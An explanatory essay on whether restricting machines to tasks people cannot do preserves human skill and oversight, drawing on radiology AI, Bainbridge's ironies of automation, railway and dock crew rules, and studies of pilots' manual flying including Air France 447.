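# Restricting automation to tasks beyond human ability as a way to preserve human skill and oversight

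## What the rule says and why it might protect oversight

A complementarity-only rule lets a machine do a task only if people cannot do it, or if the machine adds to human work instead of replacing it. Many proposals of this kind are meant to protect jobs, but another reason for them is safety. Machines make mistakes that somebody has to notice, and the people best placed to do so are usually those who could have done the work themselves. If machines do all the work, people may lose that ability or never gain it. A rule that kept machines off human tasks would keep people in practice, so they could go on catching the machines' errors.

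Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, check chest X-rays for problems such as fractures or shadows on the lung and write reports. Under the strictest version of the rule, a hospital could not use a program to write these reports or to clear normal films so that radiologists see only the suspicious ones, since radiologists can do both. The program could still do what no radiologist can, such as estimating a risk from patterns too faint for the eye. A looser version would also let it mark a spot for a second look, provided the radiologist still read the whole film.

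### Three versions of the rule

The strictest version of the rule lets machines do only what no person can do, but "can" is ambiguous. A radiologist can read any one of ten thousand films but cannot read them all by morning. A program would be barred from reading the films if the rule applies to each film separately, but allowed to if the rule applies to the whole batch.

Under an effect test, a machine may take on work if that raises the value of human work. Some economists' proposals for "pro-worker AI" take this approach. The approach depends on a distinction between automation, where a machine does a task that a person did or could do, and augmentation, where a machine helps a person who stays engaged in the work. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) classes dishwashers and automatic transmissions as automation and chain saws and stethoscopes as augmentation, and says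 developers could build AI for radiology as a collaborator.

Nobody can tell from a tool's design what effect it will have. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with systems older than today's, in which people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. So the same tool can pass a test of its effect when doctors using it are compared with unaided doctors, and fail when they are compared with the AI alone. It can also raise a doctor's output this year while weakening her ability to work without it.

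A reservation test keeps certain work for people, however well a machine could do it. Bill Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs, the subject of Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), are an example. The reasons for reserving work need not involve skill. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* lists a taste for human-made goods and services, and tasks that might call for a person's moral judgment. A reservation is easy to write down, but it protects skill only if the reserved work includes the practice that maintains the skill. For example, a law requiring a radiologist's signature on every report would not guarantee that the radiologist had looked at the film.

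### The safety argument, link by link

The case for the rule as a safety measure is a short chain:

1. To oversee a task, a person needs skill at that task.
2. Skill needs practice.
3. Automation takes the practice away.
4. So barring machines from tasks that people can do preserves oversight.

The chain is meant to protect oversight capacity, which is people's ability to detect and correct a machine's errors without relying on that machine. The closest measurable proxy is usually unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the machine switched off.

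Oversight can fail in several ways, and the rule does not address all of them. A radiologist who read films for twenty years and then handed the work to a program may lose her skill, which is called deskilling. Her trainee, who has never read a film without the program, never developed the skill, which is called never-skilling. A third doctor may be in full practice and still show automation bias by accepting the program's wrong answer or missing what it fails to flag. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes these from a fourth failure, in which an expert has not been following the case at hand. More practice helps with lost skill but does much less to keep a doctor from deferring to the program.

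Experimenters can test the link between skill and oversight by planting errors and seeing who catches them. In a mammography experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell, so skill seems to help people catch errors but is not enough on its own.

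The link between practice and skill is the best supported of the four. Studies of skill retention, which Gan and Gan summarise, show that unused skills decay, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones. Oversight is mostly cognitive, so the skills it requires would tend to decay faster without practice.

Finding out whether automation takes practice away requires looking at how people spend their working days, as well as at skill tests. Employers can restore practice through simulators or set exercises. Gan and Gan note that medical trainees have learned particular skills better through deliberate practice on simulators than through conventional clinical teaching, though simulators may not reproduce the range of cases seen in routine work. Tools also do not always weaken their users' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom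 studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. They leave open whether generative AI, which takes over composition and reasoning as well as arithmetic, will have the same effect.

Field studies that measure unaided performance before and after a machine arrives test practice and skill together. The best-known study, on colonoscopy, found that doctors working without AI detected less after AI had become routine, but this design alone cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients. Testing the conclusion of the chain would require comparing workplaces that bar the machine, over years, with workplaces that use it and with workplaces that use it but schedule practice. Gan and Gan found no evidence that isolates even the effect of changed practice on later unaided detection, and they propose a long-running study to provide it.

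The argument's first three steps, if true, show that automation endangers oversight. It also doesn't follow from them that a ban is the remedy, because a less drastic way of keeping people in practice might work as well.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts considered which air traffic control tasks to give to machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), they concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant information from long-term memory, exercising judgment, and reasoning from particular cases to a general principle. Machines were faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once. Engineers still call a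 division of labour along these lines a "Fitts list".

A Fitts list assigns each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, so it would automate a task that a person does adequately and a machine does better. The ability test would leave that task with the person. The two boundaries also move for different reasons. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and machines can now do much of what the list credited to people. A Fitts-style division therefore gives machines more work as they improve. The ability test gives them more work only as people lose skills, because machines may do a task once everyone has forgotten how to do it. To keep the rule from loosening in this way, a legislator would have to fix the standard of human ability at some date.

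In the report that gave the list its name, the same psychologists were wary of the job that automation tends to create for people, which is watching a machine. They wrote that people grow bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity, and that "in general machines should monitor humans". They wanted human tasks to involve activity, partly because activity helps people learn and stay proficient.

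### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed these worries into a full argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where an operator in a control room supervises automatic equipment. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. They never fully succeed, and the operator keeps "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

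Taking over from an automated system requires the skills that operators lose under automation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output shifts smoothly; under a novice it swings back and forth around the target. Hand skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a novice again. He also takes over only when something is wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. His knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and the classroom is a poor substitute because this knowledge grows through use and feedback. Bainbridge described never-skilling decades before chatbots, reporting a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

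Besides skill, the operator loses a sense of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their turn at the controls to get this sense. Someone who must take over at once doesn't have it, however well trained they are.

Operators also struggle to monitor automation. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. So plants add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. The irony that matters most for AI is that the operator has to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, even though the plant uses the computer because it decides better than the operator.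 Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because human judgment that is too weak to make a decision is also poorly suited to checking it.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the ironies to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction. They write that users who face one approval request after another stop reading what they approve, and that the longer users rely on an agent, the less able they are to judge it.

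### Whether the ironies support the rule

Bainbridge argued against automating everything engineers can automate and leaving people the rest. Easy, routine work keeps a person ready for the hard parts of a job, so removing it makes those parts harder. She also criticised the Fitts list because it assigns tasks one by one and doesn't account for how the operator will stay skilled and motivated.

A complementarity-only rule reverses the leftover principle, under which machines do everything that can be automated and people do the rest. Under the rule, people keep every task they can do, and machines do only what people can't. An operator who runs the plant by hand every day keeps both the skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process. "Ironies of Automation" supports the rule on this point, because it argues that operators lose both when automation takes over the routine work.

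The "impossible task" is a reason to doubt that the rule protects oversight. An ability test lets machines do only what people cannot, which is the work people are least able to check. People stay skilled at the other tasks, where there is no machine to oversee. For the rule to protect oversight, skill at the human tasks must carry over to the machine's tasks, or checking an answer must be easier than producing it. Either may be true in a given field, but the four-step chain rests on this unstated assumption. A radiologist in daily practice is well placed to notice when a program misreads fractures, but the ability test would forbid that program anyway. It is much less clear that she could catch an error in a risk estimate based on patterns she cannot see.

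Bainbridge suggested letting the operator take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was "laughable", providing simulator practice instead. This is not a ban either. It is a practice floor, a required minimum of work without the machine, which can still do the rest. She acknowledged that no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, and that the most reliable systems, where people step in least, may need the most spending on training. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for better interfaces, staff rotation and ways of preserving skill. The ironies strongly support having people do the routine parts of a job some of the time, but give little reason to keep machines off those parts altogether.

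### The nearest thing in law

No law or organisation appears to have adopted the strict ability test as a way of protecting oversight. Many American bills on AI at work instead specify who makes decisions, regardless of what a person or a machine is able to do. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* quotes some that prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI for decisions and others that require a human to make the final decision.

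The most similar rule is in an Indian jobs programme. India's rural employment Act of 2025, as published by India Code, guarantees rural households 125 days of paid manual work a year. It requires manual labour on the programme's works "as far as practicable" and bars "labour displacing machines". The Act took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the law it replaced had the same clause. The clause is meant to provide employment. Gandhi held a similar view decades earlier. In *Man V. Machine*, a collection of his remarks, he accepted in 1935 that heavy machinery had a place in public works that "cannot be undertaken by human labour". He too was mainly concerned with unemployment, although in 1924 he had also written that machines should not atrophy "the limbs of man".

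The meaning of "cannot" can widen when officials apply it, as it did in India. Rajya Sabha's *Expansion in scope of MGNREGA scheme* (2019), a written answer in the upper house of parliament, records the rural development minister's view that machines may be essential for activities that manual labour cannot carry out. The attached list allows a mechanical auger for planting trees in hard alkaline soil where nobody can dig the pits by hand. It also allows concrete mixers and power rollers. People can mix concrete by hand, but the minister cited the "quality and durability" of the works, so "cannot" had come to mean "cannot do well enough". The same reading would let an AI take over X-rays as soon as it read them better than radiologists do and the hospital set its standard at the AI's level, which would turn the ability test back into a Fitts list of what humans and machines each do better.

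## Crew rules on American railways and docks

American crew rules set how many people must be present while a machine runs, whereas India's clause limits what a machine may do. The crew rules are a form of human-reserved work. Unions have defended them mainly on safety grounds, and employers have attacked them as pay for useless work. The dispute is old enough to show what happens to a job, and to the skill behind it, after its main task is gone.

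### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A steam locomotive needed an engineer and a fireman to feed the fire, but the diesels that appeared in the late 1920s had no fire to feed. From 1933 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen made agreements with individual railroads to keep its members in the cab as helpers. In 1937 nearly all American railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement, which put a helper on practically every diesel, and a 1950 agreement kept similar terms. A federal court opinion published by vLex recounts this history and summarizes the railroads' view that the firemen had become "merely dead wood".

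Some states had crew laws before diesel locomotives existed. In 1907 Arkansas required three brakemen on freight trains of 25 or more cars, and in 1913 it required three helpers for switching across public crossings in its larger towns. The railroads fought both laws from the start, arguing that the third man was unnecessary, according to *Missouri Pac. R. v. Norwood* (1935). The laws also exempted railroads with little track, which in practice meant lines that ran only within the state, according to a case summary on Justia. That exemption is hard to justify if a third brakeman prevented accidents, though short lines may have run fewer and slower trains.

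The unions had a serious safety case for the diesel fireman. He watched the side of the track that the engineer couldn't see, passed on signals, and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed. He was also learning to drive, since railroads traditionally promoted firemen to engineer.

The railroads called the practice featherbedding, meaning pay for work that nobody needs. They estimated its cost at $500 million a year in 1959, according to Time's *The Featherbedding Fight*, and at $600 million by late 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). These estimates covered all the staff the companies considered surplus, not just firemen. The complaint had some independent support. Time reported that the federal commission that regulated railroads had found that train crews worked on average only 57% of their paid hours in 1958, down from 64% in 1947. Meanwhile, trucks,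 barges and pipelines were taking the railroads' freight.

In December 1960 President Eisenhower set up a commission on the dispute at the joint request of the railroads and five unions, according to Kennedy's *Statement by the President Upon Receiving Report of the Presidential Railroad Commission* (1962). The unions, the railroads and the public each had five members on it. The commission held 96 days of public hearings, and its public members rode trains to watch the work, according to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 154 Report*. On 26 February 1962 the public members recommended gradually removing more than 40,000 firemen from freight and yard engines.

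The public members had found that safety required a fireman only in rare situations. Their one condition, described in the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969), was that a yard engine without a fireman should have a dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the driver lets go. So they accepted that the fireman did some safety work, and they gave part of it to a machine.

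The unions did not accept the report, and a national strike loomed. On 28 August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, and the arbitrators issued their award on 26 November, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964). *Time* called it the first arbitration Congress had imposed in peacetime. The arbitrators ruled that almost all 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary" and that railroads should phase them out. They kept the dead-man condition for yard engines and left the size of the rest of the crew to local bargaining.

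After the award expired, the two sides went back to court and were still there in January 1970, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen* (1970). A national agreement in 1972 phased out most of the remaining jobs as their holders left, and turned the fireman's post into a training position for future engineers.

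The award's effect on safety is much less clear. Train accidents rose nationwide in the later 1960s, but many railroads were also putting off track repairs then, so the rise cannot be attributed to the loss of firemen. In 1968 the railroads asked the U.S. Supreme Court to strike down the Arkansas laws, arguing that the extra men no longer contributed much to safety. The evidence conflicted, and the Court left the laws in place because it held that legislators should weigh such evidence.

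The diesel fireman's job was a poor way to preserve skill. Nobody needed the skill of tending a fire any more, and the lookout work took attention more than expertise. The job was valuable as an apprenticeship. Engineers had learned to drive by sitting beside other engineers, so a railroad that eliminated the second position risked leaving its next generation without a way to learn. But it could avoid that by keeping enough trainees to replace retiring engineers, which takes far fewer people than putting a helper on every engine.

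### Payments and prohibitions on the docks

Dockworkers faced a similar choice when shipping containers arrived. On the West Coast, the longshoremen's union and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in 1960. The employers could bring in machines and drop work rules that had required extra men or repeated handling of the same cargo. In return they promised not to lay off regular longshoremen because of the machines, and paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

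East Coast dockworkers also accepted money at first. An arbitration award of November 1960 required shipping lines to pay between 35 cents and a dollar a ton on containers that outside labour had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract* still reprints the award as an appendix, and dockworkers still receive payments of this kind.

A national commission soon recommended something similar for the whole economy. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, when the fight over firemen was still recent. In its 1966 report, the commission blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand and saw no need to restrict automation. It proposed public jobs for people who could not find work, a minimum income, two years of free education after high school, and a computerised national service to match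 workers with vacancies.

Payments and retraining address the complaint that machines take away people's livelihoods. They do not preserve oversight and may weaken it, because an experienced worker who retires early is no longer there to notice when a machine goes wrong. The commission was not trying to solve that problem, but its proposals suggest that a crew rule needs a justification besides income, since a government can protect incomes more directly.

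Automation on the West Coast and on the East and Gulf coasts has since diverged. Several West Coast terminals are now fully automated or nearly so, according to an industry specialist in Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance*. S&P Global reported that in 2023 the union there was bargaining over how many mechanics would work at the automated terminals. On the East and Gulf coasts, members of the International Longshoremen's Association ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 with nearly 99% in favour, after a three-day strike the previous autumn. Fortune (2025) reported that the union was especially worried about semi-automated cranes. The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, and runs until 30 September 2030.

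The contract's main clause allows "no fully-automated terminals developed and no fully-automated container handling equipment used". It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", which covers far less than automation in general. Under a literal reading, the ban would not cover a terminal where software moved every container and one employee pressed a start button each morning. S&P Global (2023) noted that the previous contract already banned full automation.

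Other clauses in the contract protect more of the work. Unlike the ban on full automation, they give the operator something to do. Terminals may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships. New yard cranes may run by remote control, but a union operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of the cargo. Each machine must have at least one operator whenever a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

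According to an appendix on yard cranes, people can do this work well enough, since skilled operators can place containers two inches apart with help from cameras, sensors and systems that stop the load from swinging. Anyone applying the strict ability test would have to decide whether a person with that much help "can" do the task. If operators could not manage two-inch gaps without these aids, the contract would preserve a job and some skill at running the crane, but their unaided performance might still decline.

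### The two-person crew rule

Railway crews kept shrinking after the firemen left, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Most trains now carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. When some railroads began running trains with only an engineer, the old argument resumed, this time over the conductor.

*Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, a rule the Federal Railroad Administration issued in April 2024, makes two-person train crews the default. Smaller railroads that had already used one-person crews for two years may continue, and may start new one-person operations without hazardous cargo if they notify the agency. The largest railroads need approval to use one-person crews, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one. To get approval, they must show that the operation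 would be "as safe or safer than" one with a two-person crew.

This differs from a complementarity-only rule because a machine may take over the conductor's work once the railroad shows that safety will not suffer. It is closer to a Fitts list, with the burden of proof on the employer.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) sets out the evidence. The regulator pointed to freight trains that can now be nearly three miles long, and to a rise of more than 40% in the rate of human-caused accidents between 2013 and 2022. It cited research on how engineers and conductors share mental work. It also argued that positive train control, a system that stops trains automatically to prevent collisions and speeding, sometimes fails and does not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. Railway workers described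 near misses. One former engineer recalled sounding the horn and bell at a small child on the track, who did not move until the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away.

The railroads could cite the regulator's own earlier position. It had withdrawn a similar proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. Much of the concern began with a 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and 47 people died. In 2019 the regulator called the link to crew size "tangential at best" because the crew member had broken safety rules. A study commissioned by the railroads' trade association also found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

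Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the regulator had never connected the rise in accidents to crew size. She also objected that its cost estimate of $6.6 million over ten years left out the wages railroads might have saved, which the railroads considered the largest cost. The majority replied that railroads could still win approval for one-person crews, so the lost savings were speculative.

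Both sides had little data because serious accidents are rare and the largest railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, which leaves few one-person trains for comparison. The failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. The research and the stories give good reasons to think a second person sometimes helps, but they don't show how often, or whether spending the money on track or brakes would save more lives. Any railroad that wins approval must send the regulator yearly safety data, which might eventually help answer these questions. First Coast Railroad applied to run one-person crews in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

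The court upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The majority held that a safety regulator may act before accidents accumulate, and that judges should defer to its reasonable predictions. The ruling concerns the regulator's powers and leaves open whether two people are safer. The rule was still in force two days later, according to *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The railroads' associations said they were considering their options. A bill to repeal the rule has been before the House of Representatives since September 2025, as Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025) reported.

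Conductors are more plausibly keeping a usable skill than diesel firemen were. They practise their work on every trip, and some of it, such as setting a hand brake on a stopped train, is needed when the automatic systems fail. But the second crew member mostly guards against the engineer's mistakes and illnesses, so any gain in people's ability to oversee machines is partly a by-product. Separate federal rules on the qualifications of engineers and conductors address competence directly, while the crew-size rule only ensures that a second person is there.

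### Counting people and checking skill

Crew rules are unusually easy to enforce because anyone in the yard can see how many people are in a locomotive's cab. Union members are best placed to look, and they have a strong interest in reporting what they find. According to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 061 Report*, in late 1947 the firemen's union sent a strike ballot to all its members on the Pennsylvania Railroad, one of the country's largest, with a letter about three small yard diesels that the company was running without firemen.

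The dock contract needs more procedures because it also regulates software, and an update can give an existing crane more of the operator's work without changing how it looks. Employers must notify the union before they buy new hardware or software, and negotiate staffing before they use it. The union can later demand an audit by an outside firm chosen by both sides to check that the technology works as the employer described. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

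Even these audits check only the technology and the number of jobs, not whether the operator could still do the work without the machine's help. Finding that out would take a test with the aids switched off, or a required minimum amount of practice. A head count would be even harder to enforce in an office where an AI drafts documents, because there is no cab to inspect and a signature on the draft proves as little as one on an X-ray report.

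## Airline pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots usually fly the takeoff by hand, switch on the autopilot soon afterwards, and take back the controls shortly before landing. No aviation regulator appears to limit the autopilot to tasks that pilots cannot do. Regulators instead require a minimum amount of practice without it, mostly in simulators. The evidence on how well pilots fly without automation is unusually direct, because researchers can put working pilots in a simulator and switch the automation off.

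### Where the autopilot does better than people

In thick fog, a pilot may see the runway too late to land by eye. Suitably equipped airliners can land automatically in such weather by following radio beams. A strict rule limiting automation to tasks beyond human ability would allow this, but it would forbid automatic landings in clear weather, which airlines also make, partly to check that the equipment works. Crews would then use the system only in fog, without ever having watched it land their aircraft in weather where they could easily take over.

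Holding altitude is another task well suited to automation. Between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, airliners fly with 1,000 feet of vertical separation, half the older margin, and must have equipment that holds altitude automatically. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) safety bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to consider altitude when deciding where pilots may practise manual flying, and suggests heights outside this airspace.

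Restricting automation to tasks beyond human ability would leave the autopilot flying the cruise, which is most of a long flight. Pilots would again fly climbs, descents and clear-weather approaches by hand. They would still get no practice at hand-flying at high altitude, where the wings operate much closer to their limits.

### What happens when researchers switch the automation off

A pilot flying by hand has to read the instruments and move the controls, and also keep track of where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether the instruments are right. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested all of these skills in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Their 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off while following the flight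 director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two ever practised with the flight director off as well, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well. They made few serious errors on the approach to the runway, and neither the amount of automation nor recent practice made a measurable difference. They missed their target speeds more often in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing.

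Navigation went much worse. Without the flight computer, the pilots had to steer by older radio beacons and a paper chart. Four never set the final course to the runway, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 made no such error. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, but they had stopped going back to the chart to check where they were and what they had to do next.

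Without telling the pilots, the experimenters also disabled the warnings for faulty instruments and then introduced faults. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height, although other altimeters still worked. When the experimenters blocked the system that measures airspeed, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) Half the pilots then set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

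This comes close to a direct test of oversight capacity, and many of the pilots did badly. It is weaker evidence that automation was the cause, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggested that such pilots lose their thinking skills because they don't follow what the automation is doing, but these pilots may always have been worse at navigation.

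Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did test the same people twice. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot watches the automation navigate every working day. Judging by the 747 pilots' results, though, watching doesn't preserve the skill in everyone.

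Finer measurements do show a decline in hand control. Casner and colleagues counted a speed error only if it exceeded 10 knots, while *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) also recorded small variations. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots just after a routine licence check, on an approach with one engine shut down and the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle all off. Examiners judged 22% of them tolerable but notably weak, although none had failed the check. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total flying hours. Total hours made no detectable difference.

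A correlation of that size means recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Ebbatson compared practice with dozens of measures, so a few of his weaker results are probably due to chance. He found no clear link between practice and how closely pilots followed the path to the runway. Pilots also partly decide how often they fly by hand, and the good ones may do it more because they enjoy it.

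That last problem is smaller in Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), which compared groups of pilots whose routes largely determined how often they landed. A European airline picked 126 of its pilots at random. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the past 30 days. *Stirring the Pot* (2018), a later analysis of the same simulator flights by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, reports that the long-haul captains had made between three and four landings and the long-haul first officers between two and three. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet.

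The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, even though the long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the short-haul first officers about 3,400. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The later analysis also found that 78% of the short-haul pilots' flying on the glide path, the descending line to the runway, fitted a pattern of constant small corrections, compared with 57% for the long-haul pilots, who more often left small errors uncorrected.

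The two groups flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340. Airbus designed them to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that the difference could have affected the result. Both groups also used autopilots. Long-haul pilots land rarely because their flights are long, and they would land just as rarely without autopilots. The comparison is therefore good evidence that lack of practice reduces precision, but it doesn't show how much of that lack of practice is due to automation.

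The study shows that a minimum requirement may achieve little if it is set too low. Airline pilots generally need three landings in the past 90 days to stay current. The long-haul pilots in this sample made about three a month, well above the requirement, and still flew less precisely. A count of landings also ignores how long the pilot flew by hand before each one, which might be a minute.

Airlines also cannot rely on pilots' own assessments of their skill. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes a simulator study of 30 pilots, about three quarters of whom said they often practised basic instrument flying. The group's average grades on five basic manoeuvres fell well below the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard for airline pilots.

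### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Search teams recovered its flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later, and France's air accident investigators, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight. This account follows the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

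The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls at about 35,000 feet. Shortly after 2:10 in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally keep the aircraft from stalling. The situation was manageable if the crew held the nose and engine power steady and turned to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The correct speeds were back on the displays within about a minute.

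The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to go down, but the flying co-pilot corrected too little. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left the range of speeds and heights in which it could keep flying. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

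The design of the cockpit made the problem harder to understand. The crew received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point it directed the pilot to raise the nose while the aircraft was stalling. The stall warning also switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back on, and at least twice he responded by pulling up again.

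Most of the BEA's evidence about the crash fits never-skilling, in which pilots never learn a skill, better than the erosion of existing skill by automation. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. The flying pilot chose full power and a nose-up angle of around 12 degrees, which resembles the drill for a stall warning just after takeoff. The BEA thought he may have remembered that drill and forgotten that it did not apply at cruising altitude.

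There is also some evidence of lost skill. The BEA quotes an internal Air France review that had found aircraft handling "sometimes poor" among long-haul pilots and pilots trained from scratch by the airlines. But a finding about an airline's pilots in general cannot show that these two had once been more skilled.

Their response was not typical either. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight path. In the simulator test by Casner and colleagues, 14 of 16 pilots lowered the nose when the stall warning first went off, though only five added power. But the BEA found that earlier crews had often skipped the unreliable-airspeed procedure and taken the stall warning for a false alarm, so another crew could easily have made some of the same mistakes.

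A strict ability test would probably not have prevented the crash of Flight 447. The autopilot was holding the aircraft's height in the cruise, a task the test still leaves to machines. Flying every approach by hand might have made the co-pilot's first movements on the stick gentler, but it would not have taught him how an airliner behaves near its ceiling or what an unexpected stall warning feels like. If the autopilot disconnected in the cruise, a pilot would still have to take over in conditions in which he never flies by hand.

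To close that gap, the BEA recommended that EASA require regular training in flying by hand near the stall and recovering from it, including at high altitude. It also asked the European and American regulators to consider a cockpit display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, so pilots could see a stall developing.

### Regulators encourage practice but set no number

In January 2013, the FAA issued an alert encouraging airlines to include hand-flying in both training and ordinary flights. In 2016, the Inspector General published an audit of how closer FAA oversight could reduce the hazards of growing cockpit automation. A committee that advises the FAA on pilot training listed both documents when it drafted *Recommendation 16-9*, which urged airlines to let pilots occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand. The committee advised against quotas such as ten hours a month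 because it knew of no evidence for any particular figure.

The FAA's fullest guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), is not legally binding. It advises airlines to encourage hand-flying and let the captain decide when to do it, based on weather, traffic and crew fatigue. *Flightpath Management* warns that airline policies requiring too much use of automation may erode pilots' skills. The FAA still objects to setting quotas for hand-flying without scientific evidence.

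The law requires American airlines to train pilots to fly by hand through stalls, slow flight, a loss of reliable airspeed and an approach with a failed engine. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had never practised several of these in the conditions they met. The required practice takes place mainly in simulators, and how much a pilot flies by hand on ordinary flights depends on the airline and the captain.

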